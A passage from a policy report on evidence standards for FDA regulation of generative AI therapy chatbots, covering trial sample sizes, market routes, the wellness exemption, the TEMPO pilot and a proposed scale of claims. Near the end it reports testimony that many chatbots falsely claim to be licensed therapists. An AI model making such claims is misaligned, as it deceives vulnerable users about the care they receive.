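Suppose the supervised version improves PHQ-9 scores by about 1 point more than the comparison group, as the average chatbot did in the 20 trials. If the autonomous version has to keep half of that benefit, the margin is 0.5 points. With a standard deviation of 5 and 90% power, the trial needs about 2,100 people per group. The FDA's method for drugs starts from the unfavorable end of the confidence interval, which is 0.1 points. Half of that is 0.05 points, and a trial with that margin would need about 210,000 people per group.

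Nobody will run that trial, and the calculation shows that the advisers' standard makes sense only once the supervised version's benefit is well established. Until then, researchers can randomize people to the supervised chatbot, the autonomous one or no treatment, and require the autonomous one to beat no treatment by an amount that patients would notice.

### Routes to the market

The FDA has three main routes for reviewing a device before sale. A company with a high-risk device needs premarket approval, which requires it to show that the device is safe and effective in its own right. For a low- or moderate-risk device, the company can use the 510(k) route and show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. If there is no equivalent device, it can ask for a De Novo classification.

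The first generative therapy chatbot has no obvious predecessor, so it would probably need one of the other two routes. Once the FDA classified it through De Novo, competitors could name it as their predecessor and use 510(k). Each new product could then be slightly worse than the one before, as in a chain of noninferiority trials. Diana Zuckerman, president of the National Center for Health Research, told the committee that 510(k) is inappropriate for these products and that the other routes should require randomized trials.

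The FDA can reduce this risk without closing the 510(k) route. Its "special controls" for computerized therapy without AI already include well-controlled clinical trials. If it required every new chatbot to beat the same kind of control group by a set amount, a weak predecessor would not lower the standard for the next product.

Certification in another country isn't enough evidence for a clinic either. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* reports that Limbic was the first company in the UK with a mental health AI product certified as a Class IIa medical device. Class IIa is a risk category and doesn't measure how much patients improve. In the trial by McFadyen and colleagues, users of Limbic Care improved no more than people given a digital workbook.

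### The wellness exemption

Many apps never go through any of these routes. US law excludes software from the definition of a medical device if it encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to any disease. The FDA also chooses not to enforce its rules for some low-risk software that does count as a device, such as an app that offers people with a psychiatric diagnosis a coping "skill of the day". The agency judges a product's intended use from the company's statements, the product's design and how the company distributes it.

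At the November meeting, Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI argued that generative AI wellness products can remain low risk under these rules and don't need prescriptive new ones. Slingshot's app, Ash, offers support with stress and relationships. When an adviser asked how users would know that it isn't medical care, Hull pointed to repeated notices that the app can't diagnose anyone and that people should use it alongside professional care.

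Hull is right that an app for everyday stress needs no trial against a therapist, because its maker does not claim to replace one. But a notice saying so doesn't control who uses the app. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites a survey in which nearly 49% of people with an ongoing psychological condition had used AI chatbots for psychological support. Zuckerman objected that people can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis, and that people who avoid therapy are unlikely to heed a warning to seek it.

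The exemption should therefore depend partly on who uses the product. A company can invite a random sample of its users to fill in the PHQ-9. If 5% of a million users have moderate or severe depression, then 50,000 depressed people are using an app that nobody has tested in people like them. The company could then add safeguards for these users or test the app as a treatment.

### Release first, evidence later

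In 2026 the FDA also began letting some companies treat patients before it had reviewed their products. The rules are on its *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* page (TEMPO stands for Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes). The agency plans to select up to about ten US manufacturers in each of four areas, one of which is depression and anxiety. During the pilot, it may choose not to enforce the requirement that products be authorized before sale.

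In return, companies have to offer the product alongside clinician-supervised care in ACCESS, a Medicare program that pays for improvements in patients' health. They also have to collect data on how patients do, and the FDA expects them to apply for authorization eventually. The clinics and companies that treat the patients have to get what Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2* calls enhanced consent.

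*4 companies sign on to FDA’s digital device pilot*, in Becker's Behavioral Health, lists the four companies selected by August 21, 2026, two of which work in mental health. SonderMind plans an app for adults with moderate depression or anxiety to use with therapy or medication. MedTech Dive reports that the app is not meant for people with suicidal thoughts, mania, psychosis or PTSD.

The other is Limbic, whose product Unpacked uses an AI voice agent to deliver 20-minute CBT sessions by phone to Medicare patients with clinically significant depression or anxiety. According to Fierce Healthcare, clinicians review session content and each patient's progress, receive real-time safety alerts and can take over. Patients can use it from a landline, so it may reach older people who can't use apps.

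Selection for the FDA's TEMPO pilot is not evidence that a product works. The FDA states in *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) that it has not yet evaluated the selected devices' effectiveness for the uses in the pilot.

The pilot may not produce that evidence either. The FDA asks applicants for data that support "a reasonable expectation" of benefit, a set of performance goals and a statistical plan, but not for a comparison group. If a company's goal were an average fall of 4 points on the PHQ-9 in eight weeks, the waitlist group in the Therabot trial would have met it without a chatbot, with a fall of 4.22 points. Paying for improvement has the same weakness, since Medicare could pay for recoveries that would have happened anyway.

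The FDA (2026) also published a discussion paper in August 2026 on all medical devices that use generative AI. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release if devices are monitored more afterwards.

The FDA's paper sorts devices by how autonomously they act and how much harm a wrong output could do, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Devices that patients use directly may need stronger controls, because patients are less able than clinicians to spot errors. An autonomous therapy chatbot for depressed people would rank high on both autonomy and potential harm.

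AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices* describes a proposed competency-based review that combines benchmark tests with "clinical confirmation". For therapy chatbots, clinical confirmation should mean a randomized trial that measures symptoms, because high scores on benchmarks or graded transcripts may not predict recovery.

None of this is policy yet. The FDA describes *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* as a basis for discussion and invited comments until October 19, 2026.

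### Does the lack of therapists justify early release?

The best argument for releasing chatbots early is that many people who need therapy don't get any, and for them even a small benefit is worth having. Fierce Healthcare quotes Limbic's chief executive, Ross Harper, as saying that AI lets the company support far more patients with the same number of clinicians.

But some people who use a chatbot would otherwise have seen a therapist. Let C be the chatbot's average benefit over no treatment, B the therapist's benefit, and s the share of users who would otherwise have had a therapist. The other users gain C, and this group loses B − C. The average gain per user is then:

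**(1 − s)C − s(B − C) = C − sB**

Release helps on average only if s is smaller than C/B. Suppose therapy adds 3 points on the PHQ-9, as in the earlier invented example. If the chatbot adds about 1 point, which was the average in the 20 trials, release helps as long as fewer than about a third of users give up therapy for it. If the chatbot adds only 0.1 points, the limit is about one user in 30.

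The formula leaves out rare harms, which could outweigh a small average benefit. But some of the 20 trials compared the chatbot with another conversational tool, so the benefit over no care may be larger than 1 point.

The share s can also change after release. Students who used Kai became less likely to say they would seek traditional therapy, and an insurer that pays for a cheap chatbot may pay for fewer therapists. The FDA's advisers worried that underserved groups could end up with software while others see clinicians. A health service that releases a chatbot because of the access argument should therefore track how many users later start therapy and compare that rate with the rate in a group who didn't get the chatbot.

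A related argument is that people already use general chatbots for support, so delaying a purpose-built product leaves them with an untested one. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites one survey of US adults in which 24% had used a language model for mental health support and another in which 35% used AI tools for it at least weekly. This is a good reason to test better products quickly, but it justifies early release only if the new product is safer or more effective than what people already use. A company can test that by comparing its product directly with a general chatbot.

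### Are trials too slow?

Trials also take a long time. The Kai trial began in April 2025 and its results appeared in April 2026, and a developer may replace its language model more than once in that time. Jacobson told the advisers that developers should evaluate their systems continuously while the FDA audits the process. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, responded to this kind of proposal by saying that the agency too often approves products first and looks for problems later. He wanted companies to show before approval how they would deal with changes in a model's behavior. Zuckerman doubted that an understaffed agency could monitor products that change constantly.

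The FDA's main tool for handling changes to a device after authorization is the predetermined change control plan. A company lists the changes it expects to make, and if the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application for each. For AI that adapts, the FDA would look at how specific the list is, what limits apply to automatic updates, how the company will track performance, and how it will tell users about changes.

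Such a plan works well for changes whose effects a company can predict, such as new crisis hotline numbers or a revised exercise. Replacing the language model is harder to plan for because nobody can list in advance how the new model's replies will differ. The plan can still specify the test the new model must pass, such as a bridging study against the old version, and what happens if it fails.

Jacobson's proposal creates a conflict of interest because developers would evaluate their own updates. Speakers from MIT suggested that companies give outside researchers an interface for testing the current version with simulated patients. These tests would check cheaply for dangerous replies, but they wouldn't show whether patients recover.

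The need to deploy quickly is a better reason to run faster randomized trials than to skip them. A health service that randomizes its waiting list to count harms can measure symptoms at the same time. It needs about 365 people per group to detect the smallest difference that Cuijpers and colleagues thought would matter. A large service could enroll 730 people from its waiting list within weeks and have a first result three months later.

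Patricia Areán, a former division director at the National Institute of Mental Health, also described stepped-wedge trials to the advisers. In these trials, every clinic eventually gets the treatment, but in a random order. Limbic and SonderMind could use this design in the TEMPO pilot and compare clinics that have started with those still waiting. Researchers would have to adjust for other changes over the same months, and they would need many clinics to get a precise estimate.

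Insurers have a reason to ask for a randomized order of release, because it would provide evidence from both a trial and ordinary care. Bradley Karlin, of the federal health research agency ARPA-H, told the committee that insurers want both kinds of evidence and don't yet cover chatbots that work without clinicians.

### A scale of claims and evidence

Companies make very different claims for these products, so a single standard would be too strict for some and too lenient for others. The scale below is this report's own proposal, and no regulator has adopted it. It builds on the numbers from the earlier examples.

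| What the company claims | Compared with | What the trial should show | Size and follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| General support with stress or daily life | No trial of symptoms | Safe replies in simulated crises, and few missed crises in a random sample of real conversations | Repeated after every major update |
| Help while people wait for a therapist | Ordinary waiting, with general chatbots allowed | Symptoms improve by more than with waiting, and people still start therapy when it is offered | About 365 people per group, followed until therapy starts and for some months afterwards |
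| Replacement for a therapist | One-on-one therapy from experienced therapists, plus an untreated group | Therapy beats no treatment, and the chatbot loses no more than half of therapy's reliably established benefit | About 525 people per treatment group for a 1-point PHQ-9 margin, followed for at least six months |

A company that offers only general support needs to show that its product is safe, because some of its users will be ill regardless of how the product is labeled. If it also advertises that people feel less anxious or depressed, it has made a treatment claim and needs a randomized trial with a matched control.

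For the second claim, a waiting list is the right comparison, even though the FDA's advisers were skeptical of waitlists, because patients would otherwise just be waiting. Researchers also need to check whether people in the chatbot group turn down therapy when their turn comes, since a small benefit now could lead them to miss a larger one later.

The third claim needs the most evidence, and independent researchers should run the trial. The untreated group doesn't have to be as large as the others. With 525 people in therapy and 100 untreated, the 95% interval for therapy's benefit extends about 1 point on either side of the estimate, which is enough to confirm a benefit of 3 points. The untreated group can start treatment after 12 weeks, while the comparison between chatbot and therapist continues. The chatbot should be noninferior on both a blinded interview and a questionnaire, and researchers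 should keep collecting scores from people who quit.

The sample sizes in the table are calculated for symptom outcomes only and don't allow for dropout. A trial with 365 or 525 people per group will miss most rare harms, so even a product that passes should be introduced in stages. During the rollout, clinicians should read conversations, and patients should be compared with a group drawn from health records. The pace of expansion should depend on how many people the service has followed without finding excess harm.

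A company whose chatbot was supervised by clinicians in its trial needs a further trial before removing them, because the supervision was part of what was tested. It also needs one before extending the product to teenagers or to people with more severe depression. The FDA's advisers wanted large, well-controlled trials in children and adolescents before either group uses such a product, and strongly opposed unsupervised use by either group.

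Regulators and clinics should judge a product by the strongest claim that reaches its users. William Agnew of Carnegie Mellon University and Desmond Ong of the University of Texas at Austin told the committee that many chatbots falsely claim to be licensed therapists. A company whose chatbot does this is presenting it as a replacement for a therapist, even if the app store lists it under wellness. The company should have to meet the third standard or stop the chatbot from making the claim.
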